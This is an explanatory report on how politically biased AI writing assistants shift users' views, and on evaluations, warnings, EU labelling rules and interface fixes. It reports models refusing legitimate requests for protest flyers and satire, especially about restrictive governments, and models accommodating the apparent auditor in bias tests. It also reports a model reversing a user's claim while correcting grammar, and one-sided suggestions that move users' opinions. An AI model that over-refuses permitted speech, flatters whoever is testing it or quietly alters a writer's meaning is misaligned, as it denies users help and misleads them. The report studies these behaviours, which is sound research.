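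*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test for the Swedish election of September 2026. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing requests and collected 148,302 responses from six newer models. Responses from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok's responses differed most from the others on topics such as migration, crime and gender.

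All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was reliably closer to one party than to another. A model can still write one-sided texts without being closer to any one party. As Bruinsma and colleagues point out, it might use pro-environmental language on climate and tough-on-crime language on gangs. These leans may cancel out in an overall score, but a person using the model to write about climate encounters only the pro-environmental one.

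### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the company's earlier models.

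OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test grades each response separately, so it could miss a bias of repeatedly choosing reasonable points from the same side.

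Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, including requests for persuasive essays. Each model's score was how often it gave both sides equally good help.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
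| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which could have favoured Anthropic's models, although GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92% of the time in a check. The comparison was also not entirely equal because Anthropic ran its own models with their usual background instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says these instructions can noticeably affect the results.

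A high score means a model would help Nadia about equally well whether she argued for or against closing her street. It doesn't measure which arguments the model would choose if she asked for a letter about the street without naming a side. A model could pass Anthropic's test and still have many of the default stances that Röttger and colleagues found.

### Why the result depends on the question

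Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested models on Swiss politics. When 66 models filled in a policy questionnaire, their answers generally agreed most with those of left-wing members of parliament. Nine models then voted on 48 real referendums after reading official summaries. Gemini almost always refused, and most of the other eight agreed most with centre and centre-right parties.

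Some of this change may come from the format, since the questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only yes or no. The models may also have learned the referendum results in training, since the votes had already taken place. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of voters in 98% of them. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. If a questionnaire mostly proposed changes, a model that tends to vote no could look opposed to whichever side proposed them.

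A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. When Barmettler asked the models about the same referendums in Switzerland's four national languages, GPT-5.4 was consistent 98% of the time and Mistral 50%. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a similar problem with the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire that places people on a political map. Across eight models and 14 languages, a single run of the test was an unreliable guide to a model's position.

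Models also adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the same political questions and changed only what the person asking said about their identity. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models accommodate the person who appears to be testing them. A writing tool that adapts like this would tend to reinforce its users' existing opinions rather than pull everyone towards one side.

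Questionnaires create another difficulty because they force a model to choose an answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that a model that would decline to give a real user its opinion must still pick an option, which researchers then record as its preference. The most useful tests for writing tools are therefore those that ask for the kinds of text people write. Even these tests mostly examine whole texts written on request, and the same model's inline suggestions may lean differently.

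People can notice a political slant when they look at a model's answers. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. But most participants in the writing experiments missed a much stronger bias, perhaps because they were focused on their own text.

### When a model refuses to write

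A model can also make a view harder to express by refusing to help with it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, measured this for criticism of governments in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five, including Chile and the UK, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

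On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16% respectively, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. The requests came from Australia, so the laws some models cited did not apply to the person asking.

The pattern had exceptions. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. The researchers tested the underlying models directly, with a brief general instruction and the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, so refusal rates may differ in finished products.

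These refusals fit the idea of latent persuasion, since a person can get a flyer against one government in seconds and has to write a flyer against the other without help. But the attitude experiments tested assistants that offered text, and their results don't carry over to refusals, which give the writer no arguments to read. A refusal may lead some people to give up and others to write a more personal flyer than the model would have produced.

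### Replications and null results

The attitude shift has appeared on the topic of social media and on the five topics of the 2026 study. That is a good record across topics, but the two studies come from overlapping teams. Experiments by other researchers used weaker suggestions and are in some ways closer to everyday tools, but their results are less clear.

The 2018 restaurant study detected no effect on the ratings people gave afterwards. The writers had eaten at the restaurants and could rely on their own experience, and a small difference in bias may have little effect on settled opinions. The study was also small enough that it could have missed a real effect.

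The hiring experiment was larger, with 672 people, and its suggestions about Jennifer's competence did not detectably change whom participants chose. If its three groups were about equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 13 percentage points. It could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the social media experiment, where the favourable assistant raised the share of people who said yes by 10 points.

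When Welzel and Vincent combined their analytical and creative tasks, they found that people's vocabulary moved closer to the AI's suggestion, but similarity in overall meaning rose only from 0.642 to 0.676. If the suggestions had no effect on meaning, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. With 47 participants, the result is too uncertain to show whether the suggestions changed what people meant.

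These null results don't show how the effect depends on the strength of the bias. An assistant with a quarter of the bias might cause a quarter of the shift, almost none if people need to see the same side several times in a row, or more than a quarter if a milder bias is harder to notice. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to assistants whose suggestions favour one side 55%, 70% or 85% of the time.

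### One essay or a year of emails

The attitude experiments measured opinions soon after a single writing task. The closest evidence on how long such a shift might last comes from the Swedish experiments with altered survey answers, where roughly half of the shift remained a week later. Those participants had come to believe they already held the opinion, so a shift from reading suggestions could fade faster.

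The effect of repeated use depends on how much of each shift in opinion remains at the next use. If every use added a shift of the same size and half of the total faded before the next use, the total would grow from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 times the first shift and level off at 2 times. If nine-tenths faded between uses, it would level off at only about 1.1 times the first shift, and even daily use would add little.

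The shifts may also grow or shrink with practice. Two people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed checked the suggestions less carefully as they went on, which would make them easier to influence. Other people may become more critical. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) followed 283 Estonian students who used AI feedback on their essays. About a tenth thought the AI was unhelpful, and this view became more common towards the end of the semester. But the study measured how helpful the students found comments on their writing, not whether their opinions changed.

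To test directly whether the results carry over, researchers would give people the same biased assistant for several months of ordinary writing and ask for their opinions at intervals, including some weeks after they stopped using it. The researchers would also need a group with an unbiased assistant, because people's opinions change over several months anyway.

### Who is most affected?

Undecided people are the most likely to be affected, according to several of the psychological explanations and the interviews with writers. But in the 2026 study, opinions shifted even on the death penalty and other familiar disputes, so knowing a topic well doesn't by itself protect people. Many people know the arguments about the death penalty and still have no firm view.

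The 2026 study recorded opinions weeks in advance, so researchers can check whether people with firm views moved less. But a person who already answers 5 on a five-point scale can't move any higher, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Researchers would therefore have to compare each person with people in the control group who started from the same answer.

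High stakes could weaken or strengthen an assistant's influence. Nadia may check a letter to her council more carefully than a paid participant checks an anonymous post, and in the social media experiment, the posts of people who took longer to write leaned less towards the assistant's side. But she also has to sign the letter and may have to defend it to her neighbours, which could commit her to its position. In one of the older role-playing experiments, improvising a speech changed attitudes more than passive exposure did, but only when the issue was highly important. The main attitude experiments with AI did not vary the stakes.

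Younger people encounter these tools more often, whether or not they are more easily swayed by them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), 57% of those under 50 said they used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and older. Bruinsma and colleagues note that young and first-time voters in Sweden have been especially quick to adopt AI and are also more likely to switch parties between elections. The heaviest users may therefore include many of the people whose votes are easiest to change.

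### How much writing involves AI?

About half of the adults in the Pew survey used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. Among employed adults, 38% used them for tasks at work. These figures cover everything people do with chatbots, so they overstate how many people use them to write. They also leave out people who use AI only through the autocomplete in their email or phone.

In another Pew study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used detection software on a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026. The software found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

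The software makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain the increase. In early 2021, well before ChatGPT, it flagged about 1% of pages on .com sites, and most of these were probably false alarms. In 2026, it flagged around 10% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites.

These numbers don't measure how many people let AI influence their opinions. Many of the pages may be advertisements or product descriptions that don't express anyone's opinion, and a company can publish thousands of them. The software also can't detect whether a person gave the model a full draft or a single line, and it may miss a letter like Nadia's, in which only two sentences came from the assistant.

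### Similar style, different opinions

AI-assisted texts are becoming more alike in style. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as common on recently published webpages as in 2023. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) examines the trend in more than 880,000 texts.

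Researchers measured how much the complexity of writing varied among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. But the abstracts had already been growing more alike before then, and changes in AI use did not reliably predict changes in variation among the news articles, so other factors may have contributed to the decline.

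A controlled test gives stronger evidence that AI can make writing less varied in complexity. Researchers asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. The variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the collection of texts. The meaning seemed to stay much the same, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

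The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says that the models make styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning". So the study is not evidence that people's opinions are becoming more alike. A hundred people could send the council letters in much the same style, half of them for closing the street and half against. But the study also doesn't show that the models preserve the opinions people express, because a rewrite can drop a "perhaps" or reverse one claim and still get a high similarity score for the whole text.

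### Could a small shift decide an election?

A hypothetical calculation can show what it would take for a biased writing tool to change 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania, the number that Mor Naaman gave in Science News for flipping an election:

votes changed = N × s × v × e × t × p

N is the number of voters, here 7 million. The individual shift, s, is 10%, from the rise in yes answers in the social media experiment. The share of changed opinions that also change a vote, v, is unknown, so the calculation assumes 10%. Multiplying them gives 70,000 changed votes.

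The other three numbers describe how the tool is used. Exposure, e, is the share of voters who write about a relevant issue with the tool. Tilt, t, is the strength of the tool's bias relative to that of the assistant in the experiment. This assumes that half the bias causes half the shift. Persistence, p, is the share of the shift that remains on election day.

| Exposure | Tilt | Persistence | Votes changed |
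|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 35,000 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 8,750 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 2,190 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 875 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 175 |

Under these assumptions, changing 20,000 votes would require conditions close to those in the laboratory across a whole state. If half of all voters used a tool with the full experimental bias, nearly 60% of the shift would have to last until election day. If the tool had a quarter of that bias and every voter used it once, it would change only 17,500 votes, even if the shift never faded. Repeated use could change more votes if the shifts add up.

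The result depends heavily on v, the share of changed opinions that change a vote. If v were 30%, every number in the table would triple, and if it were 1%, every number would fall by 90%. The calculation also probably overstates the effect, because it treats someone who moves from undecided to yes as having fully changed their mind and assumes that the tool helps the same candidate on every issue. The Swedish results suggest that a model's leans on different issues could partly cancel out.

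Naaman's claim is therefore more plausible for a popular tool that someone has deliberately biased than for the accidental biases of current models. A weak bias could still decide a very close race, though so could bad weather in one city. Each voter who switches candidates narrows the lead by two votes, so 875 switches would overturn a lead of 1,000.

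## Do warnings and labels protect the writer?

Warnings did not detectably protect writers in either of the two experiments that tested them directly. In one, people moved towards a biased assistant's side even when researchers had told them about the bias. In the other, people approved AI-written text just as often after a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. EU law now requires companies to mark AI-generated text, but the marks mainly help readers and don't show which side the software favours.

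### Telling people about the bias

The second experiment of the 2026 attitude study tested warnings about biased autocomplete. The suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The researchers told some of the 1,097 participants about the bias before they wrote, and others immediately after. Dolan reports that neither step reduced the shift in attitudes.

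Naaman summed up the result in Scientific American as "nothing helped". This surprised the researchers, who had expected that pointing out the bias would make people harder to influence, since most people in their first experiment had not noticed it.

The experiment is better evidence that warnings don't remove the whole shift than that they have no effect. If the researchers divided participants evenly into four groups (writing alone, writing with the biased autocomplete, and writing with it plus either a warning before or an explanation after), each group would have about 274 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.24. Knowing people's earlier opinions makes the comparison more precise, but the experiment could still have missed the effect of a warning that removed a third of the shift. Williams-Ceci described the result more carefully than Naaman, telling Dolan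 that the warnings "didn't reliably reduce" the influence.

Press accounts also describe the warning differently. Naaman said the researchers told people the AI was biased, while Science News Explores' *Sneaky* compares the warning to OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice about mistakes prompts people to look for factual errors, but one-sided suggestions may not contain any. Even a notice about bias may not help much if it doesn't specify which side the AI favors.

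### Telling people that AI exaggerates opinions

Röttger and colleagues tested warnings about AI rewriting on 669 new writers. As in their main study, people wrote a paragraph about a political proposition, edited an AI version and chose between the two. This time, most also had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing and again before choosing.

One group of 154 writers saw a notice warning that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. Another group of 160 saw a notice that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant. A third group of 185 saw a notice with both messages, and the remaining 170 writers saw no notice.

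Writers who saw no notice edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the notices reliably changed either figure. Each person wrote about three propositions, so a rough calculation suggests the study could have detected a rise in editing from 23% to about 31%, but could easily have missed a rise to 27%.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people approve text that distorts their opinions, and they consider whether writers accept some distortion in return for clearer writing. But knowing what AI tends to do is different from knowing what it has done to the paragraph on the screen. Nadia could believe a notice about this tendency, find nothing extreme in her rewritten letter and approve it without knowing that readers place her draft at 60 and the rewrite at 70. Showing her those two numbers would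 better test whether ignorance is the problem.

The favourable notice didn't make people like the AI's version more, either. Perhaps writers judged the paragraph itself and paid little attention to any of the notices.

The autocomplete experiment tested whether warnings protect people's attitudes, while the pop-up experiment tested whether warnings change which text people accept. A warning might lead Nadia to edit her letter more carefully even though the suggestions still change her mind, or it might make her less likely to adopt the letter's position without changing what she writes. Neither experiment shows whether a warning on a single tool would fail both to protect attitudes and to change which text people accept.

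### Warnings against false news

The autocomplete researchers also hoped warnings would help because of research on misinformation. In a Cornell University announcement reprinted by Neuroscience News, Williams-Ceci said that warning people beforehand, or debriefing them afterwards (explaining what the experiment really involved), can give them "immunity" to false claims.

In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) examined the effects of a detailed debriefing. In May 2020, they recruited readers of an Irish news site and showed each four true stories about COVID-19 and two invented ones. One invented story claimed that people who drank more than three cups of coffee a day were less likely to get severe symptoms. The researchers then explained which stories were false.

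When 1,547 participants returned a week later, they were less likely to believe or "remember" the invented stories they had already seen. The debriefing also seemed to make them more sceptical of new ones. The study had no group without a correction, because the researchers didn't want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so some of the decline may have come from ordinary forgetting.

General warnings did much worse. Before reading the stories, some participants saw a notice, styled like a public health poster, which said that not all news is accurate and asked them to think before sharing. It had no effect on whether they accepted the false stories. Greene and Murphy also describe an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which warning people about the specific headlines they were about to see made those headlines seem slightly less accurate. They add that a debriefing usually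 has to correct the particular false claims to work.

This makes the failure of the autocomplete warnings less surprising. Telling people that an assistant is biased is more like the general poster than a correction of the coffee story. Specific corrections are also harder to write for biased suggestions. Researchers can tell people that the coffee study never took place, but the point the assistant suggested to Nadia about children cycling to school may be true. A useful correction would have to tell her that nearly all the suggestions favoured closure and that none mentioned deliveries.

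The neutral overview that Jakesch and colleagues offered participants after the 2023 experiment came close to this, but nobody measured whether it helped.

Even a warning that works at first may wear off. Greene and Murphy describe the sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim after they have forgotten the warning that came with it. Writers could forget a warning about an assistant in the same way.

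### Why writers may be harder to protect

Researchers have several plausible explanations for why warnings fail during writing, but no experiment has tested them against each other.

Writers may not see an AI suggestion as a message to resist. Someone who reads a campaign leaflet knows that its author is trying to persuade them and can argue back. A suggestion at the cursor continues the writer's own sentence, so it may seem more like help with wording than an attempt to persuade. It is still only a hypothesis that this influence gets past people's critical thinking, although Neuroscience News states it as fact.

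Another possible explanation is that a warning doesn't change how writers judge the text. Bhat and colleagues saw writers check whether they agreed with each sentence. After a warning, Nadia may look harder for sentences she disagrees with and still find none.

The interviewee who noticed the bias without a warning already disagreed with the assistant, so its suggestions looked wrong to them. An undecided writer wouldn't have that clue, even with a warning.

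A warning may also have less effect on writers who trust their ability to edit. Because they feel in control of the text, they may think they have already solved the problem of bias. The warning could even make them less careful, if they assume that knowing about the bias is enough to protect them.

Finally, a warning doesn't stop people from reading the suggestions. If the accessibility explanation is right, a better warning would help only by leading writers to stop reading them or to think of arguments for the other side.

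### A warning beside the sentence

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wonders whether people need a warning "in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions". Participants in the autocomplete experiment got their warning either before or after writing. Someone who reads a warning and then spends several minutes writing an essay may stop thinking about the warning.

In the pop-up experiment, notices appeared immediately before people edited the text and again before they chose a version, but they made no detectable difference. Good timing may therefore not be enough if the notice is general. A notice beside the sentence could be more specific. For example, Nadia could see that the last five suggestions all favoured closing the street.

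To warn writers that its suggestions are biased, the software would have to detect the bias as the text develops. A single suggestion in favour of closing a street may be reasonable, so the software would need to track the whole series of suggestions. A company that doesn't know its model leans one way on street closures wouldn't know to add a notice. If notices appear too often, people may learn to ignore them, a problem known as banner blindness.

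Writers can also take their own precautions. Naaman told Science News Explores that he writes down his thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This may well protect a writer's choice of topics, but it doesn't guarantee that the final text will match their opinion. Everyone in the pop-up experiment had written their own paragraph first, and most still preferred the AI's version.

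### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains the main European rules on telling people about AI-generated text. Companies whose text generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the duty had taken effect. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

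In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains how it interprets the article. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Three of the article's duties could affect writing tools.

- Companies must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission lists text auto-completion among the tools this duty doesn't cover.
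- Companies must mark AI-generated or altered text so that software can recognize it, and must make a way of detecting the mark available. The mark doesn't have to be visible.
- Organizations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose this. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

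Tools are exempt from the duty to mark text if they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter what the user put in. The Commission counts grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing as exempt, as long as they don't change the text's meaning, style or message. Paraphrasing that goes further needs a mark, as does text that mixes human and AI writing. Very short outputs, such as single words, don't need one.

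### Nadia's letter under the rules

Applied to Nadia's letter, the guidelines would probably work like this:

| What the tool does | Does the output need a mark? | Effect on the letter's position |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects "trafic" to "traffic" | No, this is standard editing | None |
| Suggests "safer" after "the street would be" | No, this is a single word | Adds a reason for closure |
| Adds a sentence about children cycling to school | Yes, this is new content | Adds a reason for closure |
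| Changes "I lean towards closure" to "I strongly support closure" | Yes, the meaning changes | Makes Nadia seem more certain |
| Deletes "perhaps" to make a sentence shorter | Unclear, because it looks like polishing but affects the meaning | Makes Nadia seem more certain |

The exemption depends on what an edit does, not what the user asked for. A version of Claude reversed a student's claim about self-driving cars while revising the grammar, and the result would probably have needed a mark. But the software would have had to detect the change in meaning to add one, and a tool that could do that reliably could also have avoided the change.

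Text that mixes the writer's words with the AI's is also hard to label. Suppose Nadia's letter has 14 sentences that she typed and two that she accepted. Marking the whole letter would exaggerate the AI's part in writing it, while marking only the two accepted sentences would miss a story about her niece's bicycle that she typed herself to support the suggested point. No mark could show that she left out her worry about deliveries, because there is no text to mark.

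The mark may also be lost. Information attached to a file can disappear when someone copies the text into an email. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words, is hard to detect in two sentences, especially after the writer has edited them.

### Labels mainly inform readers

The council clerk can learn from a label that Nadia used an assistant, but Nadia already knows that. The European Commission says marking is meant to help people distinguish AI-generated content from other content and check where it came from. It expects the marks to be useful to groups such as researchers, journalists and online platforms. Researchers, for example, could use them to study how much AI-assisted text people publish. But a mark shows only that AI generated or altered the text, not that the assistant offered three arguments for closure and none against.

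Readers and writers also disagree about when a label is necessary. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) asked people to judge short descriptions of AI-assisted writing. Readers were more likely than writers to think the writer should disclose the AI's help. When the writer had used AI less intentionally, readers saw more need for disclosure, but writers saw less. Inline suggestions often appear without a request, so they may be the help that readers most want to know about and writers are least inclined to mention.

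The exception for reviewed text makes sense if the aim is to make someone accountable for what a newspaper or public agency publishes. It is less convincing as protection against distorted opinions. Röttger and colleagues found that writers rarely corrected AI paragraphs, and concluded that human review is "at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing. Professional editors may be more careful than study participants, but they can't tell from a polished article how certain its author was before the AI rewrote it.

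Nadia's letter wouldn't need a visible label anyway, because she is writing for herself, not as a professional or an organization. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI comes closer to protecting the writer, since the Commission says it should help people avoid relying too heavily on AI systems. But even if that duty covered autocomplete, it would only require a notice that the suggestions come from AI. The researchers gave some participants a fuller warning than that, and those participants' opinions still shifted.

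## Which changes to the interface or the model reduce the transfer?

The best-tested change is to have the software produce several drafts and pick the one that seems about as firm as the writer's own text. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI drafts made writers seem more extreme, and this change reduced that effect by more than half. Other changes reduced how many of the AI's words or ideas people used. But none of these studies measured whether the writers' own views shifted less, so it is unclear whether any redesign reduces the AI's influence on what people think.

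The table sorts the proposals by the step they change. "Awareness" here means whether writers keep track of what the AI contributed.

| Step | Change | Tested on text? | Tested on awareness? | Tested on attitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Writers note their own ideas first | Yes, less overlap with the AI | Only feelings of ownership | No |
| Place | Ideas that could change a stance go in a side panel | No | No | No |
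| Choice | Several suggestions at once | Not for bias | No | No |
| Choice | A chatbot that argues the other side | No | No | Yes, but in conversation |
| Effort | Writers build the suggestion word by word | Informally | No | No |
| Effort | Questions replace sentences | Yes, more new ideas | No | No |
| Authorship | The editor marks AI text | Yes, less AI text | Yes, in interviews | No |
| Model | An instruction to preserve the writer's stance | Yes, no clear effect | No | No |
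| Model | Selection among several drafts | Yes, less distortion | No | No |

### Writing first, suggestions later

Delaying suggestions should help if they influence people by arriving before they have ideas of their own. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Timing Matters* with 60 people, who had to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas alone before they could use it.

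People who started alone had final ideas that overlapped less with the AI's (0.65 compared with 0.90 on the researchers' measure, d = 0.75). They also felt more ownership of the result (5.0 out of 7 compared with 4.0). They wrote more ideas on average (5.6 compared with 3.9), but that difference could be due to chance.

The design itself accounts for some of the drop in overlap, since an idea that someone wrote before seeing the AI's list can match it only by coincidence. Writing first is still useful if the aim is to get people's own ideas onto the page. But everyone argued for a claim the researchers had assigned, so the experiment can't show whether writing first protects people's opinions.

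The benefit also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's $19 million offer to settle a chemical contamination problem. A chatbot that could read the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score depended mainly on the number of valid arguments.

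| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they began without it. The overall reversal is statistically clear, but the individual differences in essay score between the 30-minute groups are not.

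The last column is the most relevant to bias. People who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Eight people in the late group had argued only against the offer until they got the chatbot, then added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour. The groups with early access also scored low on one-sidedness, but they made fewer arguments, which by itself lowers the score.

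Late access helped here because the chatbot listed points on both sides when people asked it. If Nadia finished her letter alone and then asked an assistant biased towards closing her street, she would get more reasons for closure. A delay would protect what she had already written, but not what she added or changed afterwards. In the rewriting studies, most people also chose the AI's version even though they had written their own first.

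Zhi and colleagues suggest that a tool could ask "What are your initial thoughts before I help?" or deliberately delay its response. They acknowledge that this would frustrate people who want quick help with something routine, so the software would have to recognize which tasks call for thought. For example, a pause might be useful before writing an email that explains why a colleague should lose a project, but it isn't needed for accepting a meeting.

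### Keeping new ideas away from the cursor

Bhat and colleagues propose delaying suggestions more selectively, based on whether they help people express an idea they already have or introduce a new one. They think designers could show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or stance would appear less often, and in a sidebar where the writer can consider them deliberately.

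For example, if Nadia types "The lorries wake me at", the editor could offer "six in the morning" at the cursor. It would put the idea that children could cycle to school in the sidebar, where she would see it only if she looked.

The 2023 social media experiment gives this idea some indirect support, because the assistant's bias was weaker when it completed a sentence the participant had begun. An assistant that only finished people's sentences would therefore have exposed them to less bias, although most of those completions still favored the intended side.

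Nobody has tested the proposal itself, and it would be hard to build. The software would have to judge whether a writer has a clear direction and whether a suggestion would change it. For example, the grammar of "On balance, I think the plan is" makes it clear how the sentence should continue, but the next word determines the letter's stance.

A side panel also doesn't stop people from absorbing what it contains. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, the chatbot was in a side panel, and people still claimed most of its ideas as their own a week after putting them into words. A side panel might reduce interruptions without reducing later confusion about who came up with the ideas.

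A fair test would change only the position of the suggestions. The interface in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude writing, has the same overall layout in every condition, with a text editor on the left and an AI panel on the right. In one condition, the AI's continuations appear as faded text at the cursor after a pause of about a second. Researchers could use a biased model in a similar interface, show the same sentences at the cursor to some people and in the panel to others, and then ask both groups for their opinions.

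### More options, or opposite ones

A single polished suggestion can feel like the default, so Bhat and colleagues also recommend showing alternatives, with cues about how each would change the surrounding text. For example, Nadia might see one continuation labelled "adds a reason for closure" and another labelled "raises a problem with deliveries".

The number of suggestions matters less than whether they differ. Suppose an assistant shows three independent suggestions, each with an 86% chance of favouring closure. All three would favour closure 64% of the time (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86). With a milder bias of 70%, all three would favour it about 34% of the time. Suggestions for the same sentence are usually alike, so the true figures would probably be higher.

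*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, by Kenneth Arnold and Jiho Kim, illustrates the problem with an imagined editor who is revising an encyclopedia article about a book and has just typed that the book "presents". The software suggests "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". The editor can choose any of them, but all three exaggerate.

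The software could always include an opposing option so that users have a real choice. There is some evidence on how opposing views affect people, but it comes from conversations. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked with an opinionated chatbot before discussing the issue with other people. All the opinionated chatbots influenced participants' views, and participants whose chatbot had opposed their view were more likely to shift their stance in the later discussion.

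The researchers see this as a way to prepare people for open-minded debate, and they may well be right. It also means that an opposing suggestion is a second influence on the writer, not just a correction of the biased one. It could move people further than intended, much as the suggestions written to counter a stereotype in the hiring experiment also made the candidate seem less warm. It is not yet known whether pairs of opposing suggestions leave writers' views unchanged.

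### Suggestions that take work

Arnold and Kim go further and propose suggestions that are useless without the writer's input. In their first design, the writer asks for a revision but has to type out the assistant's answer, helped by buttons that predict the next word or two. In the second, the software highlights places where the writer might make a change. When the writer points to a highlighted word, the software shows one alternative word as a clue, and the writer has to work out the rest.

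Both designs deliberately slow writing by lowering the amplification ratio. Arnold and Kim have tested them only informally. They and a few others found the designs useful for trimming and clarifying sentences, but not for larger revisions, because they draw attention to one word at a time. Arnold and Kim warn that people could still tap through the predictions without thinking, and that even writers who think about the suggestions may find their opinions influenced.

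The second warning deserves more weight than the first, because effort could strengthen the transfer instead of weakening it. People seem to be more convinced by arguments they develop themselves, and more likely to see ideas as their own when they have put them into words. If a tool gives Nadia the words "children" and "cycling" and leaves her to write the sentence, she may think harder and then believe the result more firmly.

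Biased AI assistance probably influences users less when they put effort into deciding what to say, and may influence them more when they put effort into developing a point the AI has chosen. An experiment could separate these two effects by giving all participants the same biased ideas and varying only whether they judge, rephrase or simply accept them.

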